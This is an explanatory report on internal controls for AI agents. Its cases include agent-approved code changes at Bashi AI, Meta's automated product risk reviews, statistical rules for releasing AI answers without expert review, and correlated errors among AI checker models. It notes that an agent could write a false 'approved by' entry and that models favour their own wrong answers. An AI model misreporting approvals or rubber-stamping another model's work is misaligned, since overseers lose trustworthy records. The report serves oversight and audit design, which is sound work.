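A dishonest employee who directs both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it may be able to get a harmful change through without a colleague's help, even if the agents have separate accounts. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a workflow of agents can merge roles that a company used to keep apart, and that agents sharing one model can share its flaws.

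Bashi AI still had some separation between author and approver. In the 71 cases, an engineer's account opened the pull request and an agent working for Bashi approved it, so a dishonest engineer would still have had to get a bad change past Bashi's agent. The company had less protection against Bashi himself, or against one of his agents going wrong, because his account could approve changes, merge them and suspend the rule.

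COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) sensibly advises companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. COSO is a group of accounting and auditing bodies whose internal control framework is the one companies most commonly use for financial reporting. For a pair of agents, the advice means that the person who wants a change should not write the instructions for the agent that approves it.

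Giving each agent its own account would show which agent did what, but it could also let one agent approve another's work. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them, so an agent's approval would satisfy a rule that asks only for "another account". Bashi proposes counting approvals only from a list of named people, and letting only people change the protection settings. When GitHub's own coding agent does the work, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who requested it. Other companies would benefit from the same rule, which stops people from asking an agent for a change and then approving it themselves.

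### A sufficient record

Suppose an engineer's agent changes how the product calculates a borrower's debt. A record with enough detail to answer the auditor's questions might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who prepared the change | Writing agent 2, at the request of engineer A |
| Exact version | The identifier of the final code |
| Who reviewed it | Review agent 1, with its model version and instructions |
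| Evidence consulted | The changed lines, the test run, and recalculated debts for three real borrowers |
| Decision | Accept, with no conditions |
| Person responsible | Engineer B, from an account that no agent can use |

The last entry is unreliable if an agent can write it, because the agent can type "approved by engineer B" whether or not she has seen the change. The evidence entry should come from a log of the files the agent opened and the tests it ran, rather than from the agent's own summary, which can cite the wrong documents, as Tumpati and colleagues found.

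A company should also decide what a person's approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. An auditor who assumes the engineer read every line will overestimate how thorough the check was.

A person doesn't have to approve every change. For a spelling correction in the documentation, the record could name the person who authorised the agent to approve such changes, and the limits she set. CC8.1 allows this because it doesn't prescribe a second reviewer. An entry showing that no person looked at the change is more useful to an auditor than the name of someone who may not have looked at it.

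Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using his account. He plans to give them their own identities before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals to the auditor.

### How auditors test automated financial controls

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow more detailed rules, which don't govern SOC 2 audits but address the same problem of how to tell whether a check works. The main standard, *AS 2201* from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires them to test whether a control would prevent or detect serious errors if people followed it, and then whether it operated as designed. They must also consider whether the person performing the control had the necessary authority and competence, which nobody could establish for the 71 approvals.

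The standard ranks the tests an auditor can use from weakest evidence to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. Bashi's procedure reapplies the approval rule but doesn't repeat the reviews, which would require someone to re-examine the code.

An auditor also cannot conclude that a control works just because no errors have turned up in the accounts, since there may have been few to catch.

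The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to be less risky than one that depends on a person, provided the company properly controls who can use and change the software. If a control is entirely automated, the auditor can use benchmarking, which means she tests the program once and in later years mainly confirms that nobody has changed it and that the company's controls over its software still work. She retests the program from time to time and also has to consider the data it uses, because a correct interest calculation gives wrong answers if someone alters the table of rates.

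Benchmarking works because a fixed program treats the same case the same way every time. If it blocks an invoice that is $1 above the order price today, it will block an identical one next year. An AI agent may treat identical invoices differently, so one successful test shows much less. An agent that wrongly approves 5% of bad invoices would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 60 bad invoices in a test. To be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, an auditor would need to test about 300 bad invoices and find no mistakes.

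The result may also become outdated quickly. Benchmarking suits stable programs with a reliable record of when they last changed, but a vendor can update an AI agent's model and an employee can edit its instructions. Keeping both unchanged would help, although the agent's behavior could still vary from case to case. For audit purposes, an AI agent is in this respect more like a human reviewer than Ford's matching program.

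This is another reason to have AI read the documents and a fixed program compare them, as in Theodoro and Theodoro's cheapest arrangement. An auditor could benchmark the comparison and spend her time testing whether the AI read the documents correctly.

### Guidance on generative AI since 2025

US regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In June 2025, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an AI system's steps as key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A year later, an SEC deputy chief accountant said AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance, Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*.

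On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on AI risks in financial reporting. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), its main point is that managers remain responsible for their financial statements and controls and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. Managers therefore answer to the regulator, but a company still needs records to show who made a particular decision.

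COSO gives more practical advice, though KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that it is guidance, not required controls. COSO calls generative AI "probabilistic, not deterministic" and tells companies to treat its outputs as claims that need validation. It also says each AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it.

COSO also distinguishes between relying on AI and merely using it. If AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them after seeing only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. The company should then keep the AI's instructions, settings and model version, and show how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. If the manager redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample, and documents it, the company may need less evidence about the AI. By this definition, Bashi would have been relying on his agents even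 if he had personally decided all 86 approvals from their summaries.

An agent can still post some entries without a person's approval. In one of COSO's examples, an agent posts matched entries if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the entries break no policy, and it sends the rest to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person, a record of the change, and a check on a sample of entries afterwards.

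## Product risk reviews at Meta

Meta's staff used to review new features before launch, judging whether they might violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread falsehoods and abuse. A feature could not go to users until staff approved it. An auditor can check an accounting entry against an invoice, but these reviewers had no such document to show whether a new Instagram feature would harm teenagers. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews.

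### From staff review to instant decision

Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest new contacts to teenagers. It would once have had to satisfy the reviewers, but now it fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that identifies risks and sets requirements. The requirements might include letting users turn the suggestions off and deleting location data after 90 days. The team itself verifies that it has met them, then launches the feature. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. NPR reports that the product teams decide which projects people review.

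Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. Yet the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. These accounts could both be true, because some changes in these areas carry little risk, such as a new button colour in teenagers' accounts. How much human review remains in these areas would then depend largely on how Meta sorts features by risk, and it has said little about that in public.

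Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, a system applies them, and any issue that the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and youth protection was among the first areas to get them. His account differs from the slide NPR saw mainly on whether a person looks at each product before launch. His example, a set of rules about deleting data, ended with a final human review, while on the slide, human review is the exception.

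In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, the compliance and privacy chief for Meta's products, credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The published parts of the memo include no figures.

Protti (2026) wrote in March, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, that AI strengthens human judgement and doesn't replace it. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals for problems. In most cases it does "a first pass" while experts check for accuracy.

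Protti doesn't say whether the experts check every result or only a sample. Suppose Meta does 20,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them. If experts check all 18,000 automated results before launch, Meta still has a human checkpoint. If they check 5%, then 17,100 products a year launch without a human check. A sample seems more likely, because Protti calls manual processes "the fallback" and Meta had recently cut the staff who ran them.

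### What regulators require

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, requires Meta to review its products for privacy. The requirement is in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which came out of a settlement in which the company, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion. Meta must review each new or modified product before introducing it, and record the safeguards and the decision. A product that poses a material risk, which includes any product directed to minors, needs a fuller report that also lists the safeguards Meta knew of but didn't adopt, and explains why it didn't use them.

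The order does not require a person to do the review, so an instant decision might comply if it is based on a real assessment of the risks. The order covers only personal information. Its term "integrity" means that nobody has corrupted or falsified the data, whereas Meta's integrity reviews check whether a feature spreads falsehoods. A feature that made teenagers miserable could satisfy the order if it handled their data properly.

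Users in the European Union may get more protection. According to an internal announcement seen by NPR, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland will continue to make decisions about EU products and data. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to do more to protect users from harmful content. But NPR's description of the announcement includes no commitment to have people in Ireland review each product.

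In Britain, a group of charities and experts objected in Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025) and asked the regulator, Ofcom, to state that mostly automated assessments would not normally be "suitable and sufficient", the legal standard. According to *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (Figueiredo, 2025), Ofcom answered that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it. Signatures make someone answerable, but they don't establish what that person considered, as the approvals at Bashi AI showed.

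### Testable and untestable questions

A single product review contains questions of very different kinds:

| Question about the contact suggestions | How to find out | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature read location data? | Inspect the code and its data requests | Before launch |
| Can an adult stranger message a child through it? | Try it with test accounts | Before launch |
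| Does Meta delete users' data on time? | Delete test accounts and search the servers | After the deadline |
| Does it make some teenagers ill? | Compare very large groups of users | After years, if ever |

For the first three, software can do better than a reviewer who reads a product plan, because the plan shows only what the team intends. The FTC order generally gives Meta 120 days to delete information after a user deletes it. An engineer can delete a test account and look for its contents on day 121. Meta also builds some requirements into its systems. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies privacy controls where software accesses data. These controls don't depend on what a product team writes in a form.

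However, someone still has to test whether a testable promise is being kept. In April 2018 Facebook introduced a feature to stop apps from getting new private data about people who hadn't used them for 90 days. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* describes a coding oversight that let some apps keep getting this data, apparently through requests made on behalf of the person's friends. An engineer noticed this only in June 2020, 26 months later. A tester could have found the fault with two test accounts, but only by thinking to request one user's data through the other.

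Some protections for minors can also be tested. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) repeats an allegation that children on Messenger Kids could communicate with contacts their parents had not approved, despite Facebook's assurances. Meta called the agency's preliminary findings inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, a company can test before launch whether an unapproved contact can reach a child.

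It is much harder to find out whether the contact suggestions seriously harm a small number of teenagers. Suppose 10 in 100,000 suffer such harm each year without the feature and 11 in 100,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, Meta would need to follow about 16 million teenagers with the feature and another 16 million without it for a year. It would also have to learn what happened to each of them, and no registry records harm from apps the way Sweden's cancer registry records cancers. In the meantime, Meta would have changed the feature, and the company and its critics would disagree about whether the app, the school or something else was to blame.

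Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), of the privacy group EPIC, argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI is unsuited to such questions because it only reproduces patterns and so can't identify new risks. They also argue that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to tolerate what Meta has tolerated. The first claim is too strong, because a language model can suggest ways to misuse a feature even if no earlier review mentioned them. The second is harder to dismiss, because Meta can't correct the training data unless someone learns which approvals were mistakes. If Meta's system instead applies written rules, as Sherman says, it has a different weakness, since people can't write rules for risks they haven't thought of.

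### What the questionnaire leaves out

Even a very capable system can judge a product only from the information it has. Suppose the questionnaire asks whether the contact suggestions collect new data. The team truthfully answers no, because the feature uses location data that the app already has. A reviewer who asked how the feature chooses its suggestions would learn that it pairs people who often visit the same places, so it could introduce a girl to a man who waits outside her school.

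Another team, whose feature suggests only classmates, might give identical answers. As with the two neighbours in the Robodebt example, no program could tell the two cases apart using only those records.

A product team can miss risks even when it answers honestly. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. Meta evaluates their teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An expert who has seen similar products go wrong may notice a problem that the form doesn't mention, but a team with a deadline has little reason to raise it.

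The same answers also affect whether a person reviews the product. Under Sherman's safeguard, issues not covered by the rules go to staff, but this works only if something reveals the issue. In the example, the answers would describe a feature that collects no new data, so nothing would prompt the system to escalate it.

One remedy is to get the facts from a source other than the product team, much as Ford had dock clerks, not buyers, record deliveries. Protti writes that Meta's AI looks for potential issues and gaps while engineers write code. If it reads the code itself, it could find that the suggestions use location history, whatever the team wrote on the form. An AI agent could also ask follow-up questions, as a reviewer would.

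This would be much better than a questionnaire alone, though code shows what data a feature uses but not who will use it or for what purpose. Pre-filled forms could also make the teams less careful, since confirming an answer takes less thought than writing one.

### How good the human reviewers were

The old reviews had some of the same problems. Reviewers also relied on the product team's description of its product. Protti says experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. With tens of thousands of reviews a year, some were probably rushed, and two reviewers may well have set different requirements for similar products.

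An outside assessment by the consulting firm Protiviti supports part of this criticism. It covered the privacy programme's first six months under the FTC order, long before the change that NPR reported. Protiviti concluded that the programme was well designed but needed "substantial additional work" (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). It also wrote that product teams manage the everyday controls in nearly all effective privacy programmes. This supports giving the teams more responsibility, although Protiviti also wanted stronger independent oversight of them.

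In 2023 the FTC went further and proposed barring Meta from releasing anything new until an independent assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta challenged this, and its court cases were still pending when the FTC ruled that it had the authority to change the order.

Some failures had little to do with missing information. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. They also cite reports that employees objected to letting minors use chatbots capable of romantic role-play, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, largely ignored their objections. A more perceptive reviewer, human or AI, would not have helped if the person in charge didn't act on the warning.

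A review needs the power to hold up a launch. One former Meta executive told NPR that the new process would mean "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay products. Automating reviews doesn't require removing that authority. An automated system could block a launch until a named person outside the product team overruled it and wrote down why.

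Human reviewers are inconsistent, which is a good reason to automate the testable questions, where the same rule should apply to every product. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated flagging could reduce duplicated work, though she wanted people to check the systems. Krieger also saw room for some automation. It would make sense for Meta to spend the saved time on questions that no test can settle, and to assign those questions to experts it doesn't reward for launching quickly. Protti says experts are concentrating on new and high-impact cases, but the job cuts suggest that Meta used part of the savings to reduce costs.

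### How Meta could measure the errors

Meta doesn't appear to have published an error rate for either the old reviews or the new ones. It publishes a comparison for content moderation, the separate job of deciding which posts break its rules. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its newest AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, although employees describe the change as "a mess". That comparison is relatively easy to make because someone else can judge the same post again.

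Outsiders can't calculate a rate for product reviews from the 2021 assessment either. The released version redacts even the number of documents the assessor examined, as shown by an excerpt in MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

Company-wide figures are too coarse to help. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports a 40% rise in major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta. But new or updated features rose 36%, so if the periods match, incidents per feature hardly changed. Most of these incidents may also have been unrelated to risk reviews.

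Meta could learn much more from blind parallel reviews, in which experts judge a random sample of products without knowing what the system decided. Two groups of experts would help, one that sees only the questionnaire and one that can also question the team and read the code. Suppose that among 500 products, the second group finds serious problems in 25, the first group finds 15 of those, and the system finds 12 of the 15. The system has missed 13 of the 25, but experts with the same information also missed 10 of those 13, so Meta should improve the questionnaire before it improves the model. A second expert with full access should repeat some of the reviews to show how often experts disagree.

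The samples would need to be fairly large. As with the auditor's test invoices, finding no errors in 300 automated approvals would still be consistent with an error rate of about 1%, or 180 of 18,000 products a year.

Planted cases could test whether the system catches rare but serious problems. Meta could take products that later caused trouble, describe them using only what the team knew before launch, and disguise them enough that neither the system nor a reviewer would recognise them. It could also remove an important fact from a real questionnaire and see whether anyone asks about it. Human reviewers should get the same cases, to show whether the system is worse than the people it replaced.

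Finally, auditors could take a random sample of features some months after launch and compare what each one does with what its team wrote about it. Teams that expected this would have a reason to answer fully, as with the Indonesian road audits. The FTC order already requires Meta to test its privacy safeguards every year, and bars the independent assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions. The assessor could make some of these comparisons. Meta's Irish headquarters might provide further evidence if it rejected or changed features that the automated system had approved for other countries.

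The parallel reviews and planted omissions measure how closely the system agrees with experts, who may be wrong about what harms teenagers. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want the law to require companies like Meta to publish their risk assessments. Researchers could then compare what Meta expected of a feature with what they later found, even if the evidence took years to arrive.

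## Testing an AI workflow before review stops

Meta could have experts repeat a sample of its automated reviews, but it would need to decide how large the sample must be to justify leaving the rest unchecked. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, develop a statistical method for deciding this and test it on questions about companies' financial reports. One AI model answers each question, a second scores the answer, and a rule determines which answers go out without expert review.

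### One model answers and another scores

The questions come from MultiHiertt, a public collection based on reports that contain text and several tables. One question is how fast service sales grew in a company's Mission Systems division in the year when the division's product sales were highest. The model has to identify 2018 as that year, then compare its service sales of $4,380 million with $4,458 million the year before, a fall of about 1.75%. If the model picks the wrong year or uses costs instead of sales, the answer will still look plausible.

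Cho and Sun had a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, answer each question. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the answer from 0 to 1 and explained what seemed wrong, and the small model then revised it. The two models went through ten rounds of this without seeing the answer key. The share of correct answers rose from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. If a company had released every tenth-round answer, about one in nine would still have been wrong.

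### Choosing which answers to release

A release rule in the experiment has two settings, the minimum score (0.90, 0.95 or 1.00) and the number of attempts allowed (one to ten), so there are 30 possible rules. The system releases the first answer that reaches the minimum score. If no answer does so within the allowed attempts, the question goes to an expert. The company also sets a tolerance, in this case that no more than 5% of released answers may be wrong. It then chooses a rule as follows:

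1. Draw a pilot question at random, pick one of the three minimum scores at random, and run the models until an answer reaches that score or ten attempts have failed.
2. If an answer reaches the score, have an expert judge whether it is right. Repeat until the experts have made the planned number of judgements.
3. For each of the 30 rules, count the answers it would have released and the errors among them. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were 5%.
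4. Approve the rules for which this probability is very low.
5. Use the approved rule that releases the largest share of questions. If no rule passes, send every question to an expert.

The experts judge only the answers that a rule would release, because the error rate among those can be very different from the error rate among all answers.

The calculation in step 3 is an exact binomial test. Suppose experts have judged 120 answers that one rule would release and found one error. If the rule's true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding at most one error would be

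0.95¹²⁰ + 120 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹⁹ ≈ 1.6%

If a company tested only one rule, one error in 120 judgements would be strong evidence that the rule's error rate is below 5%. But if it tested 30 bad rules, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one passed. Cho and Sun's tests overlap because several rules can release the same answer, so the risk is smaller but still serious. They use a version of the Holm method, which ranks the rules by the strength of their evidence and approves them one at a time until one fails. This keeps the chance of approving any bad rule below 10%. If the first rule in line allows all ten attempts, it passes only if a bad rule would have about a 1.1% chance or less of doing as well by luck. The rule with one error in 120 judgements would therefore fail. It would need 128 judgements with one error,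 or 88 with none.

### Results on financial questions

As the number of expert judgements rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the average share of questions that the AI could answer without an expert rose from 2.50% to 24.17%. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

These averages combine 30 runs with different results. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved nothing in 27 runs. In the other three, it chose the rule that allows ten attempts and requires a perfect score, which released 25% of the questions. With 5,000 judgements, it chose the same rule in 29 runs. The extra judgements gave the company enough evidence to use a rule that was already good, without improving the AI itself.

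The 1.20% error rate is also uncertain. Cho and Sun tested every run on the same 1,000 questions, so the rate is based on three wrong answers out of 250. The true rate could easily be 3%, which would still meet the tolerance.

Cho and Sun compared their method with simple rules of thumb that release an answer after several high scores in a row:

| Release rule | Questions released without an expert | Errors among them |
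|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 81.6% | 6.74% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 82.1% | 7.43% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| Five perfect scores in a row | 0.1% | 0% |
| One perfect score within ten attempts | 25.0% | 1.20% |

Four of the rules of thumb exceeded the 5% tolerance, and the other two automated almost nothing. Nobody could have told from the scores alone which rules would exceed the tolerance.

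Whether 5% is the right tolerance depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Out of 1,000 questions, the rule that requires five scores of at least 0.95 releases 519 more answers than the approved rule and results in 41 more errors. Under the cost rule, and assuming experts make no mistakes, the looser rule is the better choice if a wrong answer costs less than about 13 expert reviews. A company that wants rough figures for an internal discussion might accept the extra errors, but a bank that sends the answers to investors probably shouldn't.

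The results were worse on 1,676 hard questions, most of which needed at least three calculations. Of the answers that scored at least 0.90 in the first round, 13.5% were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached that score later. More attempts gave the first model more chances to get a high score from the second with a wrong answer. When a perfect score was required, only 1.5% of released answers were wrong. Yet even with 800 judgements, no rule passed at a 5% tolerance in any of the 30 runs. At a 10% tolerance, the perfect-score rule passed in 22 runs.

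The method needs so many judgements partly because it spreads them over three minimum scores. Answers reach 0.90 and 0.95 far more often than 1.00, so at most about 130 of the first 1,000 judgements would typically have concerned the best rule. With so few, one or two errors were enough to make it fail. If the company had tested only that rule, and the rule's true error rate was 1.2%, it would have approved the rule more than nine times in ten after about 200 judgements. A company could therefore use a small pilot to pick a promising rule and a fresh sample to test it. It would have to leave the pilot's results out of the test, because it chose the rule partly for doing well in them.

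### How many judgements are enough

The calculation is simplest when a company tests one rule and experts find no errors, as with the auditor's test invoices. If all 59 judgements in a test are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the rule's error rate is below 5%, because a rule with a 5% error rate would get all 59 right only 4.8% of the time. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 correct judgements. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate number needed, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

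Each error that the experts find raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Judgements to support a rate below 5% | Judgements to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and a good rule can easily fail with them. If a rule's true error rate is 1%, a sample of 59 judgements will contain at least one error 45% of the time. The company should plan a larger sample from the start. If it starts with 59 and extends the sample to 93 only after finding an error, a rule with a true error rate of 5% gets a second chance and would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%.

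The closer a rule's error rate is to the tolerance, the more evidence the test needs. In Cho and Sun's simulations with a 10% tolerance, 600 judgements were enough to approve a useful rule 90% of the time when its error rate was 5%, but a rule with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. The number of judgements needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the tolerance, and they prove that no method can avoid this growth. Running the AI more often doesn't help, because extra runs show how often answers reach the minimum score but not how often those answers are right.

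### When the guarantee stops holding

The test applies to one pair of models with fixed instructions, so the company has to repeat it whenever the supplier replaces either model.

The tasks must also stay the same. A rule that passed on reports from American manufacturers may fail on reports from Indian banks. Where money is at stake, the release rule can change the tasks. A dishonest supplier who learns which invoices the AI approves will send more like them, and the earlier random sample will contain few or none of these.

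Experts who overlook errors make the AI look safer than it is. If they notice only 60% of wrong answers, finding no errors in 59 judgements supports an error rate below about 8%, rather than 5%. Experts who see the AI's answer before working out their own may miss more errors, since people often accept a plausible suggestion.

Cho and Sun's experiment avoids this problem partly because no accountants took part. Cho and Sun judged answers using the collection's answer key, a corrected grading program and AI-assisted checks against the original reports, and a researcher settled unclear cases. They dropped 377 questions, about 4%, because they couldn't reliably determine the answer. A company can't drop its customers' unclear questions, and the AI may make more errors on them.

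Finally, an error rate counts every error equally. Suppose one invoice in 100 is for more than $100,000. A random sample of 59 has a 55% chance of containing none of these, so the AI could pass the test without being checked on a single large invoice. The solution is to test large invoices separately, using a sample of at least 59.

The company can also require more confidence where an error would cost more. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula for this. If an item has probability q of being right, review costs c, an error costs L, and a reviewed item still has probability r of being wrong, review is worthwhile when

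q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs $4 and leaves a 1% chance of error. If an error costs $50, the company should review an item only when its chance of being right is below 91%. If an error costs $5,000, it should review anything below about 98.9%. An item that is 95% likely to be right should skip review in the first case and be reviewed in the second. This assumes that the AI's confidence matches how often it is right, which the company would also have to test.

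### Two models with the same blind spots

Cho and Sun's method works even if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because experts judge the answers that get past both. A company that skips the experts and adds a second AI checker depends heavily on the models making different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of faults that both miss is

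p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two checkers' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero. When each checker misses 10% of faults, both miss 1%, so the second catches nine out of ten faults that get past the first. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and the second catches fewer than half of the faults that get past the first. Out of 1,000 faulty invoices, the company would then pay 55 instead of 10.

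Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same statements true or false, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. If two checkers each missed 10% of faults and their misses were correlated to that degree, about 3.3% of faults would get past both, compared with 1% if the checkers were independent. More faults may get through when one model checks another's work.

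Other measurements also show substantial overlap:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the set of questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions in one set, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure.
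- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% on another, compared with 13%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

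The forecasting figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary checks, because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster, while any checker could find an invoice error. Kohli's questions were also unusually ambiguous. He treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed on many questions.

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps very little. Kohli estimates that a panel is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between them. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2, and adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6. On one set of questions, the panel of nine got 72.0% right, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel.

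Having a model from a different developer review the work seems to help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even when the answers didn't show which model had written them. A company should at least avoid having a model check its own work.

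But less correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. If a checker from a different family is less accurate, that can easily cancel the benefit of its independence.

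Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A company can ask both models whether an invoice total is above the order total and, in a separate question, whether it is equal or below. If a model answers yes to both questions, one of its answers is wrong, and if both models do this, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently give the wrong answer, so finding no errors is only weak evidence that the models share none.

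When the check is a calculation, an ordinary program like Theodoro and Theodoro's may be a better second checker than another language model, because a persuasive explanation can't make it accept a wrong total.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

A low error rate on single answers can lead to a high error rate in longer work. If an agent writes a report from ten released answers, and each independently has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, about 11% of its reports will contain at least one error. At the full 5% tolerance, about 40% of its reports will contain one.

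Cho and Sun's calculation requires the pilot tasks to be independent of one another. In work such as monthly bookkeeping, they are not, because errors carry over. Fifty-nine entries from the same set of books may all be right, or many may be wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than 59 independent tasks. For such work, the company should have experts judge whole sets of accounts from different businesses.

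Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a formula for how much to leave unreviewed when errors spread. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the average harm from an unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread to other actions. The best share to leave unreviewed is

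a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

This follows if the average cost per action is c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa). The first term is the cost of review. The second is the harm, which grows faster than a because each unreviewed error can affect more unreviewed actions as a increases. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the formula.

Suppose a review costs $4 (c) and an unreviewed action does $1.20 of harm on average (h), for example because 5% of actions go wrong and each mistake costs $24. Then h = 0.3c, and with β = 1.5 the best share to leave unreviewed is about 78%, so the company should review about 22% of the actions.

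In this example, finding the exact optimum hardly matters. Reviewing 22% of actions costs $2.91 per action, compared with $3.00 for reviewing none and $4 for reviewing all. If errors spread twice as strongly, with β = 3, the company should review 61% of actions. That costs $3.46 per action, compared with $4.80 for reviewing none. The value of partial review therefore depends mostly on β, which is the hardest number to estimate.

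The formula leads to partial review only for some values of h and β. The company should review everything if h is at least as large as c, and nothing if h = 0.3c and β is below about 1.17. The formula treats all actions alike and assumes that reviewers catch every error. The company should review the riskiest 22% of actions, such as those whose results many later steps will use, and would then get more from its reviews than the formula suggests.

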